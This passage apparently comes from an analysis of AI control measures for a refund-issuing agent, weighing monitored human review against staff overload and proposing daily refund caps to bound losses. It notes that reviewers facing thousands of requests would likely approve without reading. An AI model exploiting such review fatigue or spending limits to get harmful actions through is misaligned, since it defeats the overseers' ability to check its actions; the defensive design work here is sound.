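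Review was more useful behind the monitor. It reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a scale of 10 and required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. At that rate, the refund shop's staff would get 5,700 requests a day. If each took a minute, they would take 95 hours in total, and staff would probably start approving them without reading them.

The shop can treat the employee the same way as the model and assume that the employee approves everything. It would then need a separate daily limit on the refunds that people approve. If that limit were 20,000 dollars and the limit on refunds the agent issues alone were 5,000, the shop could lose at most 25,000 dollars a day in refunds.
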